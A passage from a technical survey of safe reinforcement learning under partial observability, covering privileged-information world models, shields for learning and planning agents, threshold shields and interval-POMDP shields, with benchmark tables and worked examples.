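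PIGDreamer, the method of Huang and colleagues, adds privileged information, which is available in training but not afterwards. A simulator knows the exact position of every hazard, for example, while the finished robot has only its camera. Huang and colleagues train two world models side by side, one on camera images and one on the simulator's data. They use the privileged data in three ways:

- They train the camera model's internal description to resemble one that also draws on the simulator's data.
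- They use the data to predict rewards and costs.
- They give the data to the critics, the networks that estimate future reward and cost during training.

The policy itself uses only the camera model, so it can run without the privileged data.

Huang and colleagues compared five methods on three tasks from the Guard benchmark, in which simulated walking robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards. The table gives the averages.

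| Method | Use of privileged information | Reward | Cost | Training time relative to SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | None | 4.52 | 4.24 | 1.00 |
| Distill-Dreamer | Trains a privileged teacher, then a student that imitates it | 1.08 | 11.87 | 1.43 |
| Informed-Dreamer | Learns to predict the privileged data | 3.27 | 4.43 | 1.10 |
| Scaffolder | Gives it to critics, predictors and an extra exploring policy | 3.38 | 4.67 | 1.69 |
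| PIGDreamer | Aligns descriptions, and gives it to predictors and critics | 10.68 | 4.59 | 1.28 |

PIGDreamer's reward was more than twice SafeDreamer's, and its training took 28% longer. Most of the gain came from one task, where its reward was 14.18, compared with 2.54 for SafeDreamer. Privileged information did not make the agent safer on this benchmark, as the average cost did not improve. On the humanoid robot task, no method brought the cost below 10. Imitating a privileged teacher gave the worst reward and the worst cost, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the gap between what the teacher knows and what the student can observe.

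The evidence on whether PIGDreamer stays within its cost limit is mixed. On another benchmark, Safety-Gymnasium, Huang and colleagues set a limit of 2 per episode and report that the method met it by the end of training. In one of their comparisons, its costs ranged from 0.93 to 2.01 on five tasks. In another, its costs averaged 6.0 on four of those tasks, including 12.5 on a task in which a robot must press buttons among moving objects. The constrained methods without world models had higher average costs in the second comparison, but their limit was 25, so they were not trained to go as low as 2.

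Huang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that agents without privileged information underestimate risk. They prove that the best value computed with access to the true state is at least as high as the best value computed from beliefs. For rewards, this is the upper bound from the previous section, which holds because an agent that sees the hazard does at least as well as one that has to listen for it. The argument is less convincing for costs. For a fixed policy, averaging the expected cost over a correct belief gives the exact expected cost, so a hidden state alone does not cause an underestimate. An agent can underestimate risk if its learned description of the history is wrong, and privileged data may help correct that description during training.

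The benefit also depends on the task. In the button task, PIGDreamer did not outperform SafeDreamer. Huang and colleagues then gave an agent the privileged data directly, and it did no better, so the data they had chosen contained nothing useful for that task.

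## Shields that restrict a learning agent

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent learns which actions are harmful by taking them. A shield uses a model of the environment, supplied by the designer, to block those actions in advance. Junges and colleagues proposed their method for computing winning regions partly for this purpose. An agent that stays in the winning region never comes to harm, whatever it is trying to learn, so the same shield works with any learning algorithm.

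### The run-time loop

The designer computes the winning region once, before training starts. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. A state estimator supplies the current belief support B.
2. For each action, the shield finds every belief support that could come next under some observation. It allows the action only if all of them are in the winning region.
3. The learning algorithm chooses among the allowed actions by its usual method.
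4. The environment returns an observation and a reward. The estimator updates B, and the algorithm learns from the reward as usual.

Like the winning region, the estimator and the shield depend only on which transitions and observations are possible.

In the keyhole version of the two-door example, where each look shows the hazard's side with probability 0.1, a shield for the almost-sure reach-avoid requirement blocks both doors at the support {L, R}. It also blocks stopping, which would end the run before the agent reaches the goal, leaving only listening and looking. Once the agent sees the hazard on the left, the support becomes {L} and the shield also allows the right-hand door.

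### What the shield guarantees

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) contains one theorem for avoidance requirements and one for reach-avoid requirements. Both concern admissible policies, meaning policies that choose only allowed actions.

For avoidance, every admissible policy is safe with probability one. The proof is by induction over steps. The run starts in a winning support, and each allowed action leads to another winning support. The true state is always in the support, and a winning support contains no unsafe state. The guarantee therefore also covers every policy that the agent uses while it learns under the shield.

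If the designer has found the whole winning region, this shield is also as permissive as possible. Any action it blocks could lead to a support from which every policy risks harm, so a policy that avoids harm with probability one would never choose it. If the designer has found only part of the region, the shield is still safe but may block some safe policies.

For reach-avoid requirements, the theorem needs an extra condition, because an agent that listens forever obeys the shield but never reaches the goal. The policy must be fair, meaning that it takes every allowed action infinitely often in any situation that recurs infinitely often. Every fair and admissible policy avoids harm and reaches the goal, both with probability one. This holds because some sequence of allowed actions can lead to the goal from each support in the region, and a fair agent keeps trying all the allowed actions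 until one such sequence succeeds.

A policy that gives every allowed action a fixed positive probability is fair. Many learning algorithms explore this way, but an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may not be fair.

The theorem sets no limit on how long success may take. In the keyhole example, an agent that chooses uniformly among the allowed actions needs 20 steps on average to see the hazard and three more to open the safe door. If it looked through the keyhole only once in a thousand steps, it would need about 10,000 steps to see the hazard, and the theorem would still apply. Any incentive to finish sooner has to come from the reward. Carr and colleagues note that designers can also compute shields for requirements with a deadline, and these shields guarantee success within a finite number of steps.

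### Shields with deep reinforcement learning

Carr and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to combine shields with deep reinforcement learning for agents that cannot see the state. They used the six grid problems of Junges and colleagues, in versions with 37 to 5,976 states. Computing each shield took between 2 and 167 seconds. They trained agents with DQN, DDQN, PPO, discrete SAC and REINFORCE. REINFORCE, which updates the policy after complete episodes, trained for 5,000 episodes, and the others trained for 100,000 steps.

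The table gives the number of violations for REINFORCE, averaged over the six problems. An episode can contain at most one violation.

| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent broke the requirement in 63% of its training episodes. The theorem predicts the zeros in the second row, since the shield and the simulated environment come from the same model. These zeros show that the software works, but not that a shield would prevent violations in a real environment that differs from its model.

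Shields also made learning faster on most problems. The rewards are sparse, so an agent that keeps crashing rarely finds out where the goal is. In "Obstacle", an agent choosing at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it could not crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps. In "Avoid", where the best possible average reward is 991, unshielded agents received only −100 because they stayed in a corner that the patrolling robots could not reach.

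The unshielded agents might have done better if Carr and colleagues had tuned each algorithm for each problem, but they mostly used the default settings of a standard software library. Much of the difficulty still came from the hidden state. When the agent could see the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy on all six problems, even without a shield.

### Information without enforcement

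The belief support computed by a shield's state estimator might also be useful to a learning agent whose actions are not blocked. To test this, Carr and colleagues gave some agents the current support as an extra input. This helped them learn faster on some problems but did not make them safe. The support summarises what has happened so far, but the agent still has to learn what each action might lead to.

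One run in "Obstacle" shows how an informed agent can still hit a trap. The agent had moved an uncertain distance and could have been in any of several cells. Its DQN estimated a value of 784 for going south and 733 for going west. Going south was much better from some of those cells and risky from others. The agent went south twice and hit a trap, which carried a penalty of 1,000. Like the rover in the cave, it had accepted a risk in some cases for a better average, which an almost-sure requirement forbids.

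In another experiment on "Obstacle", the agent received the observation, the belief support and the shield's list of allowed actions, but was free to ignore the list. It did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation. The benefit therefore came mainly from enforcing the list rather than from the information in it. Seeing the belief support could still benefit a shielded agent by helping it estimate how much reward to expect. With the observation alone, it needed about 2,000 episodes to learn this.

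### Where the shield barely helped

In "Evade", an agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it. A random policy reached the door about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one, and a shield improved the trained agent only slightly. Carr and colleagues explain that the shield often blocked nothing, and when it did block an action, the agent often had an equally good alternative. Unshielded agents also rarely collided when they took the risks that the shield prevented.

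In "Refuel", a shield lowered the reward when episodes were short, but not when they were longer. The rover has to cross a grid without running out of fuel, and the distance it moves is uncertain. An unshielded rover could rely on lucky moves and often arrived in under 13 steps. The shield made it turn back to recharge whenever it might become stranded, so it needed several attempts and sometimes ran out of time in short episodes.

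### Removing the shield after training

A designer might want to remove the shield once the agent is trained, for example because the shield is too cautious or because the trained policy is easier to analyse by itself. When Carr and colleagues suddenly removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, violations became common. A shielded agent never experiences the consequences of the blocked actions, so it has no reason to learn to avoid them.

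Gradual removal applied the shield with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0. The agent then took a few of the actions that the shield would have blocked and learned from the penalties, while the shield still prevented most of the harm. Part of the difference between 27 and 1,867 violations arises because the shield stayed on longer, but the difference after training, 5 against 502, suggests that the agent had learned to imitate the shield. The claim in the paper's abstract that such agents "remain safe" after initial learning is too strong for an almost-sure requirement, which even five violations break.

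### Shields for online planning

Some agents plan while they act instead of training a policy in advance. POMCP, a widely used algorithm of this kind, represents the belief by a collection of sampled states called particles. Before each move, it simulates many possible futures from these particles, then takes the action with the best average result. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) added shields to POMCP in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*.

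In their example, a robot crosses a grid of 36 cells to reach a flag worth 1,000. Each move overshoots by one cell with probability 0.2. Hitting an obstacle costs only 5, so POMCP may choose a route that risks a collision. Sheng and colleagues describe two places to apply the shield:

- Prior pruning checks the actions available now and removes the unsafe ones before the simulations begin.
- On-the-fly backtracking checks every action inside the simulations as well. The planner then does not base its estimates on futures that the shield would later forbid.

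The second method usually earned more reward. Unlike plain POMCP, the shielded planners avoided the unsafe states in the experiments. They took about as long as plain POMCP to plan each step.

However, particles weaken the guarantee. Suppose ten particles are in a cell from which moving east hits an obstacle with probability 0.2. If the planner simulates the move once from each, all ten simulations miss the obstacle with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, in which case the shield allows the move. With 50 particles, the probability falls to about 0.00001. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the samples can omit unsafe states and call for enough particles, but no finite number is enough for every model. An agent could avoid the problem by tracking the exact belief support alongside the particles.

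### Building a shield in parts

Because the number of belief supports grows exponentially, computing one shield for a large model may be impossible. Sheng and colleagues also divide the model into parts. In their four-room grid, they first compute the winning region for the room with the flag. The cells from which the robot can win there become the goals for the neighbouring rooms, and the algorithm continues backwards until nothing changes.

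*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) applies a similar idea to learning agents. Each part of the model contains some of the states, plus any states the agent can enter from them in one step. For a part's shield, a run ends when it leaves that part. If the belief support spans several parts, each shield covers the portion in its own part, and the agent may take only the actions that all the shields allow.

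They prove that no run obeying the combined shield reaches an unsafe state, provided that the parts together cover all the states and include every possible starting state. The theorem does not guarantee that the combined shield allows any action. Suppose one shield handled state L of the two-door example and another handled R. The first would let the agent open only the right-hand door, and the second only the left-hand one. With the support {L, R}, the combined shield would therefore block both doors. The agent could still listen, but if it could only open doors, it would have no allowed action.

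The table gives computing times for some of the larger problems. The limit was 100,000 seconds.

| Problem | States | Seconds for one shield | States in each part | Seconds for shields in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 | 101 | 1,504 |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | Over the limit | 145 | 1,605 |
| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | Over the limit | 1,235 | 860 |
| Evade, 10 × 10 | 16,391 | Over the limit | 7,121 | 1,609 |
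| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Over the limit | 10,032 | 4,601 |

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu claim that their method handles environments a hundred times larger than before, but the state counts they report show a smaller increase. The largest "Intercept" problem they solved in parts has about five times as many states as the largest one they solved whole, and for "Obstacle" the ratio is 1.6. They give no state count for the full model of the largest "Evade" problem, so its ratio is unknown.

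Agents with a shield split into parts reached the goal in 75% of training episodes, compared with 90% for a single shield and 25% for no shield. After training, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded 95% of the time. The paper reports 3,153 and 1,023 violations without a shield, the same numbers as in 2023. These are probably not new measurements, since this study used four problems instead of six.

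### Several agents that cannot communicate

Shielding becomes harder when several agents act at once, because whether one agent's action is safe depends on what the others do. Suppose two robots stand on either side of an empty cell, and either may enter it, but not both. A central shield could allow three of the four combinations of entering and waiting. If the robots cannot communicate, each needs its own list of allowed actions, and every combination from the two lists must be safe. The designer has to let one robot enter and make the other wait, even though the reverse would be equally safe.

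Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, automate this division. The designer writes a short program that describes which joint states are safe at each stage. Their software turns the program into a central shield, then splits each set of safe joint actions into one list per agent, keeping as many combinations as possible. Each agent's shield tracks the states that the central shield might be in, given what that agent has observed, and allows only actions that are on the agent's list in all of those states.

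The shields were tested on robots moving at random in small grids. The permissive design below has a separate case for each combination of observations. The cautious design searches for actions that are safe in all of these cases. "Failure" means that a shield had no action it could guarantee to be safe.

| Grid, robots and range of vision | Shield | Collision | Failure | All reach targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
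| 4 × 4, two robots | None | 0.727 | 0 | 0.273 |
| 4 × 4, two robots, one cell | Cautious | 0 | 0 | 0.055 |
| 4 × 4, two robots, one cell | Permissive | 0 | 0 | 0.906 |
| 4 × 4, two robots, no vision | Permissive | 0 | 0.325 | 0.295 |
| 4 × 4, three robots, one cell | Permissive | 0 | 0.414 | 0.256 |
| 4 × 4, three robots, two cells | Permissive | 0 | 0.022 | 0.533 |

Neither shield allowed a collision. The robots mostly stayed where they were under the cautious shield and usually reached their destinations under the permissive one, as long as they could see enough. The result is limited by failures, in which the shield has no safe action available. A real robot must still do something at that point, and the guarantee does not cover what happens next. Yang and Yoshida therefore use the model checker PRISM to compute the lowest and highest probability of failure over all policies before the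 shield is deployed.

### Why a threshold is harder to enforce

All the shields described so far enforce almost-sure requirements. In the original two-door example, without the keyhole, such a shield never lets the agent open a door. A designer who accepts some risk needs a shield for a threshold requirement, which involves a probability between zero and one. Junges and colleagues observed that the winning region has no counterpart for such requirements, because there may be no single largest set of situations from which the agent can act freely.

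A common approach is the δ-shield, which judges each action separately. Let V(s) be the smallest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the smallest it can achieve after taking action a there. With δ between 0 and 1, the shield allows a if

δ · Q(s, a) ≤ V(s).

With δ = 0.5, for example, an action's risk may be at most twice the smallest achievable risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule does not keep the total risk below any chosen threshold.

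In their example, the agent sees the state and chooses twice between a careful action and a risky one that causes harm with probability 0.1. A final step then causes harm with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. The smallest achievable risk is therefore 0.1 at each choice. Taking one risky action raises it to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is less than double, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows the risky action both times. An agent that takes it both times has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. If the limit is 0.2, one risky action stays within it but two exceed it. With twenty choices instead of two, the same shield would permit a total risk of 0.89.

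The δ-shield can also be too strict. If some policy avoids harm completely, V(s) is zero and the shield allows only actions that keep it at zero. In the two-door example, the agent can always stop, so the shield would never let it open a door, whatever the value of δ. An additive version limits each increase in risk instead of the ratio, but the increases still add up. In the tiger problem, a limit of 0.04 would allow every opening under the best policy, however many a run contained.

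### No shield is both safe and fully permissive

A shield could work better if it remembered the risks that the agent has already taken. However, Heck and colleagues prove that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield, even with unlimited memory, can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged.

For a threshold of 0.5, the proof uses an agent that moves to one of two places, each with probability 0.5. In each place, it can take a harmless action or one that certainly causes harm. A policy that causes harm in only one place has a risk of 0.5 and is therefore safe, while a policy that causes harm in both has a risk of 1.

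Now suppose the agent is in place A and proposes the harmful action. The shield has to decide without knowing what the agent would have done in place B:

- If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the safe policy that is harmful only in A.
- If the shield allows the action, it must block the harmful action in B, because otherwise an agent that is harmful in both places would have a risk of 1. It then interferes with the safe policy that is harmful only in B.

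A shield observes only one run, but a threshold on the probability of harm applies to all possible runs. The same conflict arises for the two robots beside the empty cell. Either robot may enter the cell, but not both, so a rule applied to each robot separately must specify in advance which one may enter.

Heck and colleagues study fully observable models, but the impossibility also applies to POMDPs. An MDP is a POMDP whose observations reveal the state, so a method that produced a safe and fully permissive shield for every POMDP would also produce one for every MDP.

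It also appears in the two-door example. Suppose again that the agent can listen only once, so that opening the more promising door carries a 0.2 risk of harm, and that the limit on this risk is 0.1. If the agent opens a door only after "left", or only after "right", the total risk is 0.1, which just meets the limit. If it opens a door after either observation, the total risk is 0.2, which exceeds the limit. A shield that has just received the observation "left" cannot determine whether the agent would also have opened a door after "right".

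### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues propose shields that each give up part of the ideal. The optimistic shield keeps an account of the risk that the agent has added by departing from the safest policy. After the states s₀, …, sₜ and actions a₀, …, aₜ, this is

Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · (Q(sₖ, aₖ) − V(sₖ)),

where Pr(hₖ) is the probability of the run so far up to step k. The shield allows an action as long as the account stays within the threshold minus V(s₀). Otherwise it permits only the safest actions.

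In the example with two risky choices and a limit of 0.2, the agent may add a risk of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first risky action adds 0.09. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it and the total risk stays at 0.19.

However, the account includes only the current run, and the shield treats every other branch as if the agent behaved as safely as possible there. In the two-door example, opening a door after "left" adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the risk, which is just within the limit, and opening one after "right" adds the same amount. The shield allows both, so the total risk is twice the limit. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the agent's behavior in any single run is consistent with some safe policy.

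The pessimistic shield makes the opposite assumption, that the agent does as much harm as possible in every other branch. It allows a risky action only after the agent has acted safely enough to meet the threshold under this assumption. This makes every policy safe, but in the two-door example it never lets the agent open a door. The worst policy opens the door that the observation points to, which has a risk of 0.8, so the agent has to lower the risk by 0.7 to meet the threshold. Choosing the better door after "left" lowers the risk by only 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3.

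Saturated shields lie between these extremes. A saturated shield is safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. A model usually has many saturated shields. In the two-door example, one allows opening a door only after "left" and another only after "right". Others divide the risk by allowing the agent to open a door with probability at most x after "left" and at most 1 − x after "right". In every case, the total risk is at most 0.5 × 0.2 × (x + 1 − x) = 0.1.

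Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes one directly. Instead, they build a shield from a log of the agent's proposed choices:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next choice in the log, together with the history in which the agent proposed it, and add it to the shield.
3. Compute the highest risk of any policy that the enlarged shield allows. If it exceeds the threshold, remove the choice again.
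4. Repeat for the rest of the log.

Every intermediate shield is safe, and with enough data the result approaches a saturated shield. Which choices the shield accepts depends on their order in the log. If the log for the two-door example begins with the agent opening a door after "left", the shield accepts that choice and later rejects the one after "right".

The agent can also build the shield as it acts, updating it between episodes. The shield blocks a new choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode on. Updating the shield during an episode would be unsafe. It could be enlarged to allow opening a door as soon as the agent heard "left", but the same could happen after the agent heard "right" from the same starting point, and the total risk would again be 0.2.

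### How the new shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor, a power-management problem and two drone delivery tasks, using a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent and a random agent. The table gives some of the results. Each entry shows the probability of harm, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The classical shield permits only the safest actions. The last two columns are for shields built during operation and shields built from a log.

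| Problem and agent | Limit | Harm without a shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Built online | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 0.020 | 0; 0.020 | 0.100; 0.204 | 0.100; 0.202 |
| Power management, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 0.771 | 0.479; about 1 | 0.047; 0.839 | 0.050; 0.848 |
| Smaller drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 0.207 | 0.240; about 1 | 0.160; 0.538 | 0.200; 0.656 |
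| Larger drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 0.160 | 0.139; 0.915 | 0.197; 0.733 | 0.200; 0.743 |
| Smaller drone task, random | 0.2 | 0.962 | 0; 0.722 | 0.052; 0.839 | 0; 0.722 | 0; 0.722 |

The additive δ-shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of problem, agent and limit. It often behaved like the classical shield or as if there were no shield. The constructed shields stayed within the limit and usually allowed more than the classical one. The last row is an exception, because a random agent seldom repeats a history and the log therefore contained little that the constructed shield could reuse. In that case, the δ-shield happened to be both safe and more permissive. The pessimistic shield was overly cautious in these tests, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the additive δ-shield.

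Most of the constructed shields came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 additions. They used less than 500 megabytes of memory and handled at least 700 queries per second. Heck and colleagues also tried shields that use only the current state. These need less data but often allowed no more than the classical shield, which suggests that enforcing a threshold usually requires memory of earlier steps, even when the agent sees the state.

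Extending these shields to problems with hidden states would mean replacing states with beliefs. The optimistic shield requires the smallest achievable probability of harm from each belief, which an algorithm can approximate. The pessimistic shield requires the largest, which no algorithm can approximate in general because doing so is as hard as approximating the best chance of reaching a goal. If the problem has a fixed number of steps, an algorithm can in principle compute both.

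Threshold shields depend on the transition probabilities, unlike shields for almost-sure requirements. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore builds shields from models learned from sampled transitions. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues estimate the probabilities while the agent explores and recompute the shield as the estimates change. The agent's early safety then depends on data it has not yet collected, and they name the balance between exploration and safety as one of the main difficulties. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) addresses the related case of an agent with unreliable perception.

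## Safety when the sensor's errors are only estimated

The agent in front of the two doors knows that its sensor is correct with probability 0.8. For a robot that interprets camera images with a neural network, this probability is unknown. Its designer can only estimate the error rates by testing the network on images whose true state is known and counting the mistakes. Calculating the rates would require a model of how every position, shadow and reflection affects the pixels.

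William Scarbro and Ravi Mangal address this case in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. They assume that the designer knows exactly how actions change the state and is uncertain only about the network's error rates. In TaxiNet, one of their test problems, an aircraft uses a camera to follow a runway's centre line. The model has five levels of distance from the line, three levels of heading and one failure state. The observation is the network's estimate of the state.

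### Why supports and point estimates both fall short

A shield that uses belief supports needs only a list of possible errors, not their rates. But a neural network can confuse many states with one another, so the supports stay large. The shield blocks any action that is dangerous in some state in the support, whether that state has probability 0.0001 or 0.49. If the aircraft might be on either side of the line, steering left and steering right could each be dangerous, so the shield blocks both. When Scarbro and Mangal computed the support-based shield of Carr and colleagues for TaxiNet, its winning region was empty.

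More data doesn't remove the difficulty, because no sample can show that a confusion is impossible. If a confusion never occurs in 100 test images, its true rate could still be 0.036, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

The opposite approach is to treat the measured error rates as exact and track a single belief. Suppose the network in the two-door example is correct on 80 of 100 test images for each hazard position. With an accuracy of 0.8, opening a door at a lead of three carries a risk of 0.015. But the 95% interval for each accuracy runs from 0.708 to 0.873. If both are really 0.708, each "left" reading multiplies the odds that the hazard is on the left by 2.4 instead of 4, and the risk at a lead of three is 0.066. A shield with a risk limit of 0.05 would then let the agent open the door too early. The problem is worst for states that appear in only a few of the test images.

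### An interval for each error rate

Let Z(o | s) be the probability that the network reports o when the true state is s. Suppose n of the test images show state s and the network reports o for k of them. Scarbro and Mangal use the Clopper–Pearson interval for Z(o | s). With an allowed error of α, its lower end is the value of Z(o | s) at which k or more reports of o would have probability α/2, and its upper end is the value at which k or fewer would. They prefer it to the narrower Wilson interval because it contains the true Z(o | s) with probability at least 1 − α for every sample size.

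The safety argument holds only if all the intervals are right. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities. Let λ be the resulting lower limit on the probability that all are right. TaxiNet has 16 × 16 = 256 intervals, so λ = 0.95 leaves each an error probability of about 0.0002. A confusion that never occurs in 100 images then has an upper limit of 0.088, compared with 0.036 for a single 95% interval. Scarbro and Mangal note that the sum overstates the probability that at least one interval is wrong, because the counts for one state come from the same images and so are related.

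An interval POMDP specifies an interval for each observation probability instead of an exact value. It represents every sensor model whose observation probabilities lie within these intervals and sum to one for each state.

### From one belief to a set of beliefs

Each of these sensor models gives a different belief after the same history, so the shield has to track a set of beliefs. The exact set soon becomes too complex to track. Bayes' rule multiplies uncertain probabilities and divides the products by their sum, which can make a convex set nonconvex, and the number of corners grows exponentially with time. Scarbro and Mangal therefore store only a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. The beliefs within these bounds form an outer approximation, a larger set that contains every belief in the exact one.

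They update the limits with linear programs, which find the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. After action a and observation o, the constraints come from the steps of Bayes' rule:

1. Predict the next state. For any belief b within the current limits, the probability of state s′ before the observation is y(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s), which is already linear.
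2. Weight each state by w(s′), an unknown number in the interval for Z(o | s′). The product u = w · y is not linear, so replace it with four linear inequalities that every true product satisfies. For instance, if y is at least L and w is at least w⁻, then (y − L)(w − w⁻) ≥ 0, so u ≥ L · w + w⁻ · y − L · w⁻.
3. Divide by the total of the weights u. Rescaling all the variables so that the total becomes a constant makes this step linear without any loss of precision.
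4. For each state, solve one linear program for the smallest possible new probability and another for the largest.

The inequalities in step 2 and the separate limits in step 4 allow every belief that some sensor model produces, but they can also allow beliefs that no sensor model produces.

The method also allows the error rates to change from step to step within their intervals, which makes the set larger still. In the two-door example, "left" followed by "right" returns the belief to 0.5 if the accuracy is known. If the two accuracies are unknown but fixed, with each between 0.708 and 0.873, the belief afterwards could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65. If they may change between the readings, the range is 0.26 to 0.74. Scarbro and Mangal accept the wider range partly because the shield can then update its limits at each step instead of recomputing them from the whole history.

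### Which actions pass

The shield builds on a simpler shield for an agent that sees the state. Let C be a set of safe states. An action is acceptable in a state of C if it keeps the next state in C with probability at least γ. When the agent sees only the network's reports, an action's score is the smallest probability, over all beliefs in the set of beliefs, that the action is acceptable in the true state. One more linear program computes this score, and the shield allows the action if the score is at least a threshold β.

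Scarbro and Mangal work through an example in which the system is in one of two states and never leaves it. The current probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor gives one of two observations, and it now gives the observation o. The interval for the probability of o is 0.65 to 0.95 in state 1 and 0.10 to 0.50 in state 2. For the other observation, the intervals are 0.10 to 0.30 in state 1 and 0.60 to 0.80 in state 2. Since the probabilities of the two observations must add up to one in each state, the probability of o must be between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1 and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2.

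The new probability of state 1 is lowest when the old one is lowest and the observation favours state 1 as little as possible:

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 = 7/13, or about 0.538.

It is highest at the opposite extremes:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54 / 0.62 = 27/31, or about 0.871.

An action that is safe only in state 1 therefore has a score of 7/13, and the shield blocks it at a threshold of 0.6. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would compute a belief of 0.4 / 0.55, or 0.727, and allow the action. A support-based shield would block the action no matter how often the sensor reported o, because state 2 always remains possible.

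### Two probabilities in one guarantee

Suppose the agent starts in C and takes only actions that pass. The main theorem then guarantees, with probability at least λ over the test images, that the agent stays in C for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ.

The outer probability, λ, concerns the images, which the designer collects once. If they are misleading, some interval misses the true error rate, and the theorem guarantees nothing about any run of that agent. If every interval contains the true error rate, the inner probability describes how often runs stay safe. With λ = 0.95, running the agent a million times does not reduce the 5% chance of misleading images, because every run relies on the same intervals.

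The inner bound comes from multiplying the steps together. As long as the run has stayed in C, the next action is acceptable with probability at least β, and an acceptable action keeps the state in C with probability at least γ. Each step therefore preserves safety with probability at least βγ. In all four of the paper's test problems γ = 1, which leaves βᴴ:

| Threshold β | Bound for 20 steps | Bound for 25 steps | Bound for 100 steps |
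|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.122 | 0.072 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 0.358 | 0.277 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.818 | 0.778 | 0.366 |
| 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.975 | 0.905 |

The threshold β applies to each step, so a designer who wants a given level of safety over a whole run has to calculate β from that level and the number of steps. For example, staying safe for 20 steps with probability 0.95 requires β = 0.9974, while the highest threshold in the paper's experiments was 0.95.

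In the experiments, runs avoided failure more often than the bound guarantees, because the bound treats every unacceptable action as immediately fatal. At β = 0.95, 66% of the TaxiNet runs avoided failure over 20 steps, compared with a guaranteed 36%. On a version of the Obstacle grid problem, the figures over 25 steps were 94% and 28%. These experiments test only the inner probability, because Scarbro and Mangal always chose the simulated error rates from the intervals.

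### Four case studies

The test problems were TaxiNet; CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole; and modified versions of Obstacle and Refuel, two of the grid problems on which Carr and colleagues tested support-based shields. In this version of Refuel, the robot cannot observe directly whether it has crashed or run out of fuel. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning proposed the actions. When a shield blocked a proposed action, a random allowed action replaced it. If the shield allowed no action, the run ended as "stuck".

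Each table entry gives the percentage of 200 runs that failed, followed by the percentage that got stuck, at the threshold with the fewest failures. The "sampled beliefs" shield tracks 500 beliefs computed from randomly chosen sensor models. It may miss the worst belief, so it has no guarantee.

| Problem | States; observations | Interval shield | Single belief | Sampled beliefs | Latest observation only | Support-based |
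|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16; 16 | 25.5; 21.5 | 35.5; 15.5 | 26.5; 26.5 | 8.5; 91.5 | 9; 91 |
| Obstacle | 50; 3 | 5.5; 80.5 | 16; 52.5 | 8.5; 86 | 1; 99 | 1; 99 |
| CartPole | 82; 82 | Too slow | 1.5; 0 | 0.5; 0 | 1.5; 0 | 1.5; 0 |
| Refuel | 344; 29 | Too slow | 0; 84 | 0; 100 | 0; 97.5 | Too large |

The support-based shield blocked nearly every action on TaxiNet and Obstacle, and no run under it finished safely. On CartPole, a single observation almost identifies the state, so all the shields that could run did equally well and the intervals were unnecessary.

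When thresholds were chosen to minimize failures, the interval shield failed less often than the single-belief shield on both problems where it could run, but it got stuck more often. When thresholds were chosen to maximize safe completions, the single-belief shield safely completed 63% of TaxiNet runs and 42% of Obstacle runs, compared with 53% and 31% for the interval shield. On Refuel, the shield that used only the latest observation completed 97% of runs and failed in 3%.

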